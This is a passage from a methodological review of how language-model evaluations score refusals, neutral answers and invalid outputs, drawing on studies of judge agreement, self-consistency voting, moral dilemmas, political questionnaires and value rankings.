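All the rates so far come from the labels of one judge, Haiku. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by the same rubric. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 responses, with a kappa of 0.62. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed was 27.3% with Haiku and 32% with the Llama judge. Changing the judge therefore raised the rate by 4.7 points on the same outputs and with the same categories.

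The most common disagreement was over 1,580 responses that the Llama judge labelled REFUSE and Haiku labelled PARTIAL. Summing Larsen's cross-table shows that PARTIAL was one of the two labels in three quarters of all disagreements, as one would expect of a middle category with vague boundaries. The remaining quarter is more surprising, because it includes 940 responses that the Llama judge labelled REFUSE and Haiku labelled COMPLY, almost a third of all the responses Haiku labelled COMPLY. One such label among 19 refusals is enough to put a request among the 4.3% that went from full refusal to full compliance. That figure is therefore less certain than its derivation suggests, and nobody can tell which judge was right without human annotations.

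The same cross-table shows what merging does to agreement between the judges:

| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| PARTIAL merged into COMPLY | 92.2% | 0.72 |
| PARTIAL merged into REFUSE | 94.2% | 0.55 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. Merging PARTIAL into REFUSE makes the models look most consistent. It also gives the highest raw agreement between the judges but the lowest kappa (agreement corrected for chance), because both judges then put more than nine in ten responses into one category.

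Larsen also recalculated the rate using only the responses on which the judges agreed. The share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen advises against reading this 9.3-point difference as judge error. Two judges can make the same mistake, which the filter would keep. The filter may also remove real changes in the model's behaviour, because a model that behaves inconsistently tends to write borderline responses, and judges disagree about those. The rate also could not have risen, since dropping individual answers from a series can remove a change of label but never add one.

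Exactly identical responses provide a better test of judge error. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the same text with all five seeds for 154 requests, but Haiku, the judge, still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on only 1 of 643. These label differences can't come from the model being tested, and Haiku's default temperature of 1.0 probably contributed to them. Evaluators comparing scoring rules should therefore save the labels with the outputs and merge the saved labels, because judging the texts again for each rule would add the judge's randomness to the comparison.

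### Invalid outputs as abstentions or as a wrong answer

A method called self-consistency tries to get a correct answer from a model by asking the same question many times and returning the most frequent answer. This method also has to handle outputs that contain no usable answer. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, scored stored outputs in two ways, with nine outputs per vote. Their main rule treats an invalid output as an abstention, which takes up one of the nine places but adds no vote. The alternative rule counts all the invalid outputs for a question as votes for the same wrong answer.

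On SuperGPQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the choice of scoring method changed accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points. On an older collection of logs, in which 22.64% of outputs were invalid, it changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points. The largest change was for Vicuna-13B on a two-option task called Snarks, where accuracy fell from 68.29% to 19.18%.

Suppose an evaluator takes a vote among nine outputs, of which three give the correct answer, two give a wrong one and four are invalid. If the evaluator counts the invalid outputs as abstentions, the correct answer wins by three votes to two. If the evaluator counts them as one answer, that answer wins with four votes. The four outputs may have nothing in common except that a program couldn't read them, so counting them as one answer can create false agreement. The same problem affects an inconsistency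 rate when an evaluator counts a refusal and an empty string as a matching pair.

The rule also changes the comparison between models. On Snarks, an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, scored 74.12% with abstentions and 72.88% without them. Its lead over Vicuna-13B was 5.8 points with abstentions and 53.7 without. A program that can recognise invalid outputs can keep them from winning a vote, so the abstention rule seems the better guide to how the method would perform. But Vicuna-13B's 68.29% under that rule does not show that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its single outputs had an average accuracy of 28.18%.

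The number of outputs counted as invalid depends partly on the program that reads them. Gui and colleagues compared two ways of scoring Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's outputs on a set of mathematics problems: a parser that extracts mathematical expressions, and a stricter rule that accepts only the last boxed answer. The stricter rule left 36.50% of outputs without a usable answer and cut accuracy from 54.92% to 37.36%. For a further-trained variant of the model, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy, 78.53% and 78.41%. An evaluator who used only the strict rule might conclude that the first model often fails to answer, when many of its answers were in the wrong format.

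Comparisons like these need logs that keep non-answers separate from wrong answers. When Gui and colleagues assumed that a SuperGPQA log recorded only whether each output was correct, they could only narrow the accuracy of voting to an interval between 16.28 and 33.48 points wide, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid outputs, which takes almost no space to store, narrowed the intervals to between 11.44 and 21.47 points wide.

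### When missing answers depend on the condition

An evaluator who drops non-committal answers and compares the rest across conditions assumes that the dropped answers would not have changed the comparison. This assumption is safer if every condition loses the same kind of answer at the same rate. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* that the rates can differ.

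Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments with ten models. The original experiments tested whether people process information to be accurate or to reach a conclusion they already favour. Participants read about a policy, along with material meant to encourage one of these motives, and rated their support on a numerical scale. The models received the same texts and had to reply with numbers, but in many runs they gave no rating. Pate and colleagues call this opting out, although the prompts did not offer the models a way to decline.

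In the first experiment, on an American energy law, the share of missing ratings depended on the motive the prompt encouraged for three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku). In the third experiment, on oil drilling and immigration, the share differed between the control and the other conditions for six of the ten models. In the fourth experiment, the share did not differ significantly between conditions for any model.

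Dropping refusals can bias a comparison. Suppose a model rates a policy 5 in 60 of 100 runs and 3 in the other 40, for a mean of 4.2. In a second condition the model has the same tendencies, but it refuses in 30 of the runs that would have ended in a 3. The mean of the remaining ratings is 4.7, so the second condition appears to have raised support. Inconsistency rates can be biased in the same way. If a new wording makes a model decline on the items where its answer would have changed, dropping those items makes the wording appear to have no effect on consistency.

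Pate and colleagues guarded against this by excluding a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its responses were missing in any condition. This limits the bias from missing responses, since restoring a tenth of the ratings can move the mean of a seven-point scale by at most 0.6. But only three of the ten models gave enough responses in all four experiments. Excluding whole models therefore shifts the selection problem from responses to models, and the main finding, that models do not reproduce human motivated reasoning, rests mostly on the models that answer most often.

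It's also unclear how many of the missing ratings reflect reluctance. Pate and colleagues suspect an internal mechanism that keeps models from responding, and four of the five reasoning models failed to give enough responses in at least two experiments. In early tests, though, the reasoning models often failed to respond when output was limited to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), so the researchers doubled the limit. Some runs may still have hit it before the model answered. If so, part of the difference between conditions could come from how much reasoning each prompt led to. The count of missing ratings isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, but it shows that dropping those ratings was not neutral.

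### Disagreement with a negated proposal

Merging can't raise an inconsistency rate as long as the evaluator relabels the answers in the same way under every condition. Two audits of moral dilemmas show what can happen when the relabelling differs. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 scenarios. In one of them, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The model read one of four proposals and had to agree or disagree, with 30 samples for each version. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. After this conversion, the rates of endorsement over all scenarios were:

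| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 49% | 61% | 97% |

Elkins and Chun score each model on each scenario by subtracting its lowest endorsement rate from its highest. The average score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that negation is the main cause of the instability, and that models react to "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

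The prompt was a forced choice, so the study has no category for outputs that neither agree nor disagree. It counted outputs the software couldn't parse as missing, which were 3,705 of 43,680. The paper's 39,975 valid decisions must include some from three models that Elkins and Chun excluded, because the other 23 could have produced at most 38,640. Gemini 3 Flash received a perfect score of 0.00 with 12% of its outputs missing. In the second audit, the same model scored 0.18 on an equivalent measure. The papers don't show whether the missing outputs explain the difference.

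With the conversion undone, the small open-source models disagreed with the four proposals 71%, 80%, 54% and 97% of the time. They could have been ignoring "not", but they could also have had a general tendency to disagree. With only two options, "disagree" may be the closest a model can get to declining the question. A model that disagreed with everything would receive the worst possible score, because its answers would count as rejecting the robbery under two proposals and endorsing it under the other two. This is the mistake of merging deferrals into "no" before swapping the answers to a negated question. A model may also hold that an act is permissible but not required, in which case it can disagree with both "should" and "should not" without contradicting itself.

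The second audit, which Elkins and Chun (2026) report in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, makes it possible to check the conversion. It covers 16 models and the same four kinds of proposal. Two annotators read 198 of the outputs, including the reasoning that followed each decision, and sorted them into five classes:

| Human label | Outputs | Counted as endorsement by the binary rule |
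|---|---|---|
| Supports the action | 64 | 63 |
| Opposes the action | 110 | 25 |
| Uncertain, or it depends | 12 | 8 |
| Refusal or invalid | 11 | 5 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 | 1 |

The binary rule counted 102 outputs as endorsements, but 39 of them (38.2%) were not. None of the 9 outputs counted as endorsing a plain "should" proposal were errors, compared with 26 of 57 for the version that rejects the goal. The sample contains extra outputs from the negated proposals, so the 38.2% would probably be lower in the full data.

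Human coding made the models look more stable than the binary rule did. In the annotators' labels, after weighting, support for the action was 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the negated goal. The binary rates, with the 16 models counted equally, were about 28%, 42% and 65%. With human coding, the range across these three proposals shrank from roughly 37 points to 16, and support fell instead of rising from "should" to "should not". The human figures are rough because the annotators saw few outputs from the affirmative proposals. Elkins and Chun conclude that the instability is real but that the binary rule exaggerates it.

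Non-committal answers account for only part of the exaggeration. Of the 39 false endorsements, 13 were uncertain, refusing or invalid. In 25 others, the reasoning opposed the action that the decision seemed to endorse. The output format required the decision before the reasoning, so a model could answer "disagree" and then give reasons for the opposite answer. A third category would have caught the 13, but people found the 25 only by reading the reasoning.

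## Experiments that allow models not to choose

Elkins and Chun's audits required models to answer "agree" or "disagree", so they don't show what the models would have answered if the prompt had let them decline. To find out, an evaluator has to run the models again with an extra option or without the demand to choose. Unlike re-scoring, this may change the outputs.

Consistency can then rise or fall. Suppose the landlord's model must answer yes or no to 100 requests in two wordings, and contradicts itself on 20 of them. If the evaluator adds "undecided" as an option, and the model picks it under both wordings for those 20 requests while nothing else changes, the inconsistency rate falls from 20% to zero. But if the model also picks it under only one wording for 30 requests that used to get the same answer twice, the rate rises to 30%.

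### Removing the demand to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of twelve earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same four options but left out the instruction to pick one.

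Most of the models then gave few valid answers or none. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the fourth, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, chose one for only one proposition. Among the Llama 2 models, the share of valid answers ranged from 6.5% (7B) to 45.2% (13B). Even the most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

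Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but 63 of the 100 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side only. Six were refusals. Labelling all 100 as refusals would therefore misdescribe most of them, and the 22 one-sided answers might count as weak commitments under a different coding rule.

The researchers also tried four prompts meant to force an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the harshest included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave 100% valid answers under all four. The GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%, while the GPT-4 models still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models chose an answer when given plain instructions but not when the prompt contained a threat. Because "forced choice" prompts can have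 such different effects, readers need to see the exact prompt a paper used.

The effect of forced choice on consistency is clearest for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Under a prompt that threatened the user's job, it gave valid answers to 98.4% of the propositions. Röttger and colleagues then asked the questions in ten slightly different wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". On 23 of the 62 propositions, the model agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Without forcing, it had given only one valid answer, so it had originally taken no side on at least 22 of those 23.

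Forcing may have produced the contradictions, or it may have revealed that the model had no stable view, which its disclaimers had hidden. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not repeat the ten wordings without forcing. Röttger and colleagues make the more basic objection that a side the model picks only under pressure is poor evidence of its political values. That seems right for claims about values, but in a product that always requires a label, the contradictions are a real defect, whatever the model would have written without forcing.

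### Adding an option to abstain

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, came closer to a direct test. They used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, and compared each model's answers across paraphrases and across related questions on the same topic. Their main experiments only let models support or oppose a topic. In an appendix, they added an option to abstain, such as "I don't know", and reported that most models became slightly more consistent.

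Their measure works on probabilities. For each wording $i$ they recorded how the model distributed its probability over the option letters, which gives a distribution $P_i$ over the labels "supports" and "opposes" (and "neutral" when the model could abstain). The distance between two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

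They then found the centroid $C^*$, the distribution with the smallest average distance to all the $P_i$, and used that average distance as the inconsistency score. A model that spreads its probability the same way under every wording scores zero.

The highest possible score depends on the number of labels. With two labels, the worst case is a model that is certain of "supports" under half the wordings and certain of "opposes" under the other half. The centroid is then an even split, and Moore and colleagues give the score as about .46. With three labels, the worst case divides the wordings equally among all three, and the score is about .56. (Working through the printed formula with natural logarithms gives 0.22 and 0.32. The published maxima are the square roots of these numbers, so the scores probably use the square root of the divergence, which statisticians call the Jensen–Shannon distance.)

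Moore and colleagues divided each score by the maximum for its number of labels, so that scores in both conditions run from 0 to 100%. On that scale, every model was slightly more consistent when it could abstain, except Yi on paraphrases. They also charted the undivided scores and found no significant change in them.

Dividing each raw score by the maximum for its condition can produce the improvement by itself. A model that flips completely between "supports" and "opposes" and never abstains would have a raw score of .46 in both conditions. After the division, its score would be 100% without the option to abstain and 82% with it, so the model would look 18% less inconsistent although none of its answers changed. A raw score could rise by as much as a fifth when the option is added and still be lower after the division.

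Dividing by the maximum score has some justification, since the same raw score, like the same raw inconsistency rate, is a somewhat better result with three labels than with two. But the maximum is reached only if the model spreads its answers over all three labels. A model that hardly ever abstains is effectively choosing between two, and the division makes it look more consistent because of an option it barely uses. The finding that abstention makes models more consistent therefore depends on the divisor. The undivided scores support only the weaker claim that Moore and colleagues detected no effect in either direction.

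### Neutral answers about values and in dilemmas

Mahajan and colleagues provide the fullest test of how an option not to choose affects results, because they added it separately to the abstract questions and to the dilemmas. They treat the 24 models' answers to the abstract questions as stated preferences and the models' choices in the dilemmas as revealed preferences, two terms from economics. The study covers 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from an earlier benchmark that derived them from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

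For the stated preferences, each model compared every pair of the 16 values in both orders and under five templates, for a total of 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions. In the forced version, the model had to pick one of the two values. The expanded version added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" (which also covered "I cannot decide").

The test of revealed preferences gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In a typical one, the model is an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. The benchmark labels each action with the values that support it, so every choice counts as a win for some values and a loss for others. Here too, an expanded version added the options "Equal" and "Depends".

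Mahajan and colleagues turned each set of answers into a ranking of the values from 1 to 16. They ranked the stated values by their share of wins, and the revealed ones by Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rate players from wins and losses. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings match. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of value $i$, it is

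$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{16\,(16^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

The models used the neutral options a great deal. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the stated answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while the 8B Mistral models gave neutral answers nearly every time. The researchers compared three protocols:

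| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral options | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral options | Neutral options | Near zero or negative for many models |

By the formula, a correlation of 0.2 means a value's two ranks typically differ by about 5.8 places (root mean square), and 0.7 means about 3.6 places. So Llama 3.1 405B looks fairly inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on whether the abstract questions let it stay neutral.

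Both the rise and the fall occurred because the researchers excluded neutral answers before building the rankings. Among stated preferences, this removes the weak ones. In an invented example, each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions, and a model has a clear preference in 40 of the privacy questions and 40 of the creativity questions. When the prompt forces a choice, a habit of wording decides the other 110 in each set.

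| Value | Wins in clear cases | Wins in weak cases | Share of wins, forced choice | Share of wins, neutral answers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 36 of 40 | 35 of 110 | 47% | 90% |
| Creativity | 4 of 40 | 75 of 110 | 53% | 10% |

Forced choice ranks creativity above privacy because the weak cases, which favour creativity, outnumber the clear ones, which favour privacy. If the model uses the neutral options for the weak cases, those cases are excluded and privacy ranks higher. If its choices in the dilemmas also favour privacy, the correlation rises. Mahajan and colleagues explain the rise this way, and their explanation is plausible.

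Some of the rise may also come from a change in templates. The forced baseline reproduces the earlier benchmark's protocol, whose templates varied a good deal in wording, while the expanded version uses five new, more uniform templates. Excluding non-committal answers also means that each value is compared with a different set of alternatives. If a model commits on adaptability only when the alternative is creativity, and picks adaptability every time, adaptability wins 100% of its counted comparisons and ranks near the top without having been compared with a strong rival.

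Excluding neutral answers leaves too few revealed choices to rank the values reliably. The researchers left out models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model just under that limit would have only about 30 decisive dilemmas to rank 16 values from. Values that hardly appear in those dilemmas keep roughly their starting ratings, and a few choices determine the order of the rest. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items has a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone often produces correlations anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that any model acts against its stated values.

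Excluding non-committal answers may even hide agreement. A model that answers "Depends" to nearly every abstract question and nearly every dilemma gives the same kind of answer in both settings, so it would count as consistent under three-way scoring. Once the researchers exclude those answers, only the exceptions remain, and a correlation near zero makes the model's values and choices look unrelated. The exclusion penalises the model for being consistently neutral, as it did with the second invented model in the arithmetic above.

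Mahajan and colleagues describe excluding neutral answers as "a methodological choice that has consequences for our results", and they call the correlation an unreliable summary when few decisive choices remain. They conclude that future work should model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it, although keeping the neutral answers would have created widespread ties in the rankings.

Statistical models that do this already exist. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rank competing arguments with the Rao–Kupper model, which gives each item a strength $s$ and sets

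$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1.$$

The probabilities that $i$ wins and that $j$ wins add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. A neutral answer then counts as evidence that two values lie close together. This would suit "Equal Preference" but fits "Depends" badly, since a model may strongly favour privacy in one situation and truthfulness in another.

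The protocol also affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, the stated and revealed values of more capable models matched more closely when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (rank correlation 0.58, *p* = 0.02). When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and not significant. The linear correlation under the first protocol was also not significant (0.42, *p* = 0.11), so the evidence that capable models are more consistent is weak under any protocol.

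In a last experiment, the researchers placed each model's own stated ranking in its instructions, told it to follow that order strictly, and ran the forced dilemmas again. If the rankings captured stable priorities and the models applied them, the models' choices should have matched their rankings more closely. The match improved for a few small models but got worse for many others, including all the Claude models. This may reflect how poorly models follow a list of 16 priorities, so it doesn't show that the rankings were wrong.

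### Labelled verdicts and free-form advice

Mahajan and colleagues listed the neutral answers as options, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually lists no options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares the two situations, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

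The standard prompt asked for one of the forum's verdicts first and an explanation afterwards. A second prompt reversed that order, and a third moved the same instructions into the system message, the part of the input that normally holds a developer's instructions. In the fourth condition the model received only the post. A classifier model then sorted its free-form reply into one of five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the reply gives no verdict. (The paper names the classifier as GPT-4.1-mini in one place and Gemini in others.)

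The full comparison covers 1,200 texts, most of them posts that the researchers had rewritten in some way. These are the results for the 100 unaltered posts, with four models each, next to the models' disagreement with themselves when they saw the standard prompt three times:

| Comparison | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, three runs | 8.3% |
| Standard prompt and explanation first | 22.8% |
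| Standard prompt and system message | 22.5% |
| Standard prompt and post only | 55.0% |

When given only the post and no instruction to judge it, models gave no verdict in 21.0% of replies, compared with 0.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation first and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message. The forum's labels include one for "more information needed", so the prompts that used them may have allowed a non-committal answer. If so, the models rarely used that option.

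Withheld verdicts explain less than half of the 55.0%. If the standard prompt produced almost no withheld verdicts, they account for 21 points, and the other 34 are changes from one committed verdict to another. Dropping the withheld verdicts would leave 34 changes among 79 pairs, or about 43%, still nearly twice the effect of asking for the explanation first. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator also fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, a larger drop than withheld verdicts alone could explain.

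The coding step makes these numbers less certain. Free-form replies, unlike labelled verdicts, have to be interpreted, and two people who sorted 100 of them agreed on only 66.1% (a kappa of 0.57). The sample contained extra ambiguous replies, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher. But the two often disagreed about whether a reply meant "no one is at fault", which is a committed verdict, or gave no verdict at all, so some of the 34 points may be coding error.

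When the researchers reduced the categories to whether the reply blamed the narrator, agreement rose to 88.7%. Across all 1,200 texts, there were 1,715 cases in which the model blamed the narrator under the standard prompt but not under one of the other three, and 395 cases of the reverse. Part of this imbalance may come from how Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected the texts. They chose them so that GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator in half of them under the standard prompt, far more often than in the forum's posts as a whole, and verdicts under a different prompt would tend to move back towards the usual pattern.

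Besides the pressure to choose, the free-form condition removed the labels, the instruction to judge, and the request for an explanation. The models may have given supportive advice because the prompt read as a request for it. The study therefore can't show how much of the change would have come from adding an explicit opt-out to the standard prompt. It gives stronger evidence about how responses differ between the two formats, so an evaluation with labels can overstate how readily a model blames the person who asks.

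### Training a model to commit

Evaluators can change how often a model commits to an answer by changing the prompt, and developers can change it through training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and learned from its own preferences. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie, so they scored a contradiction as a non-committal answer.

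The trained model wrote in a more prescriptive style, with more "must" and "should" and fewer concessions. The researchers tested its consistency by reversing the order of the two actions in the moral scenarios from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. They also ran the untrained model, both without examples and with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or to improve the behaviour under test.

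| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Ambiguity recognised | 16.0% | 19.1% | 30.3% | 22.1% |
| Verdict flips, clear-cut scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Clear-cut scenarios called irresolvable | 5 of 587 | 3 of 587 | 103 of 587 | 32 of 587 |
| User's framing accepted | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

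Training more than halved the flips in ambiguous scenarios. The trained model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often, so it didn't become more consistent by giving a verdict in every hard case. Declining to choose doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because recognised ambiguity rose by only 3.1 points while flips fell by 7.7.

With the random examples, the model seems more likely to have gained consistency by not committing to an answer. The examples cut flips in ambiguous scenarios to 4.3%, but the model then called more than one in six clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, and flips in clear-cut scenarios rose. Results from the ambiguous scenarios alone would have made the examples look successful.

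Training made the model's verdicts more consistent when the options changed places, but it did not make them better. On a set of fables with a known moral, the model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Another test used posts from people seeking advice and presented each conflict from both sides. A model that judges independently should not side with the narrator both times, but the untrained model did so in 45.3% of cases and the trained one in 44.0%.

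The trained model also accepted the user's framing of the problem more often, in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2% before training. Each version judged its own replies for these figures. When a larger model rescored the same replies, the rates were much higher, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The two judges agreed so poorly on individual replies that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trust only the direction of the change. They also trained only one small model, once in each configuration, although the same pattern appeared in two variants of the training.

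They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to adopt the easiest premise, which is the one the user supplied. They have not tested whether a model accepts users' framing more often as it becomes more decisive during training. If it does, a user who describes a quarrel unfairly would get a firmer answer from such a model, and the same one each time, but it would be based on the unfair description.

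## Whether models defer consistently

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reported how often their model recognised ambiguity before and after training. Such a rate can stay the same even if the model declines different questions each time. Suppose the landlord's model defers on 20 of 100 requests under one wording and on 20 under another. If these are the same 20 requests, the manager knows which ones to expect. If the two groups don't overlap, the wording alone determined whether 40 tenants had to wait for the manager.

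An evaluator can measure this by merging yes and no into "committed" and comparing each request across the two wordings. For the first invented model this gave 24%, the share of mixed pairs. The calculation needs both answers to every item. If a study publishes only the deferral rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ under two conditions, the share of items on which the model switched between committing and deferring lies between

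$$|r_1-r_2|\quad\text{and}\quad\min(r_1+r_2,\;2-r_1-r_2).$$

If a model is asked the same questions twice and defers on 20% each time, its decision whether to defer could have changed on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. Equal rates therefore don't show whether any decisions changed, although a difference in rates shows that some did, sampling noise aside.

### Wording of the third option

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs but has stopped, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well. The model can choose Patient A, choose Patient B, or "decide randomly". Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Across all 19, the models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6%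 of the people in an earlier study chose Patient A.

Dickerson and colleagues had found that models rarely flip a coin between kidney patients, though their patients also differed in age and health. To check whether the label of the third option explained the contrast, Hosseini and colleagues tried four labels on nine configurations of five models:

| Third option | Chosen, all five models | Chosen, without the two models that always chose it |
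|---|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% | 63% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% | 60% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% | 52% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which supplied four ninths of the trials, took the third option every time, whatever its label. Among the other three models, changing the label cut the rate at which they took it by more than half. Hosseini and colleagues call the label's effect small and point out that models still declined to choose in a majority of trials. That is true of the pooled trials, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite account for three quarters of the trials in which a model declined.

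Much of the drop may come from a difference in meaning. A lottery gives one of the two patients the kidney, while "decline to choose" leaves open who gets it, or whether anyone does. A model that picks a lottery over Patient A may still pick Patient A over no decision, so it can consistently choose Patient A when no lottery is offered. The first three labels make a better test of wording, because they all describe an equal chance. Their rates are within 6 points of each other, or about 10 without the two models that never varied. An evaluator who codes both "decide randomly" and "decline to choose" as non-committal groups an answer that settles the case with one that leaves it open.

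The session format made about as much difference as the fourth label. In each session of the main experiment, a model answered questions on 18 scenarios in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. When the researchers put every question in a fresh prompt, the share of random decisions across all 19 configurations fell from 83% to 64%. A model that can read its earlier answers can repeat them, so long conversations may make deferral look more consistent than it is. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the format does not inflate their main findings. Random allocation remained the most common choice, but the 19-point drop suggests that the format inflated its lead.

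Extended reasoning changed how often some models chose Patient A. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8% of trials without extended reasoning and 1.7% with it, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 58.9% without it and 46.1% with it. The other five models that ran in both modes chose Patient A in at most 5% of trials in either mode.

Some changes in the models' answers had a reason in the scenario. Models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when Patient B had known the risks, but in 7.5% when Patient B had not known them and had no easy access to the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning randomised every kidney and lung cancer trial, but in 85% of hip replacement trials it chose the patient who had never smoked. The hip scenario mentions that smoking raises the risk of infection after surgery, which is a medical reason to treat the patients differently. Stenseke and colleagues'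 defence of reasonable inconsistency covers cases like these, but not changes caused by the session format.

For some models, randomising may be a settled position. In a separate run, five configurations explained their decisions. In 97% of the 279 trials where a model rated Patient B highly responsible but still randomised, the explanation acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This figure is rough because a program identified the reasons by keyword. The stated reason also may not be what produced the choice.

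### Defining the neutral answer

The kidney scenarios have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the deferral rate is an improvement. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* audits a benchmark of 2,615 stories that each have a correct label, which makes it possible to check. The correct answer is "Neither" when the cultural norm in the prompt does not apply to the story. The researchers tested seven models with the original prompt and with three versions that each added a short clause. The vague clause allowed "Neither" for a situation that is "neither clearly A nor clearly B", without defining that condition.

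These are the averages when the prompt contained a specific rule:

| Clause added | "Neither" on neutral items | "Neither" on yes/no items | Accuracy on yes/no items | "Neither" on all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5% | 92% | 18% |
| Vague clause | 66% | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| Definition of "Neither" only | 80% | 20% | 79% | 38% |
| Definition of all three answers | 73% | 5% | 93% | 26% |

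The last column, calculated from the number of items of each kind, shows that adding one clause can more than double the rate of non-committal answers. More than half of the improvement on neutral items came with the vague clause. The researchers infer that part of the improvement came from telling the models they could use the option, and only the rest from defining it.

When the prompt defined all three answers, accuracy on yes/no items no longer dropped, and most of the gain on neutral items remained. Defining only one option may draw models towards it, so evaluators who add an opt-out would do better to define the substantive answers too.

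The vague clause and the full set of definitions led to nearly the same overall rate of "Neither", about 26%, but on different items. The full definitions produced more correct neutral answers and fewer mistaken ones, which the overall rates don't show.

When the prompt named a country but gave no rule, none of the clauses helped much. Models answered "Neither" on 5% of neutral items with the original prompt, 17% with the definition of "Neither" and 19% with the vague clause. Without a rule in the prompt, a model has little information for judging whether the rule applies.

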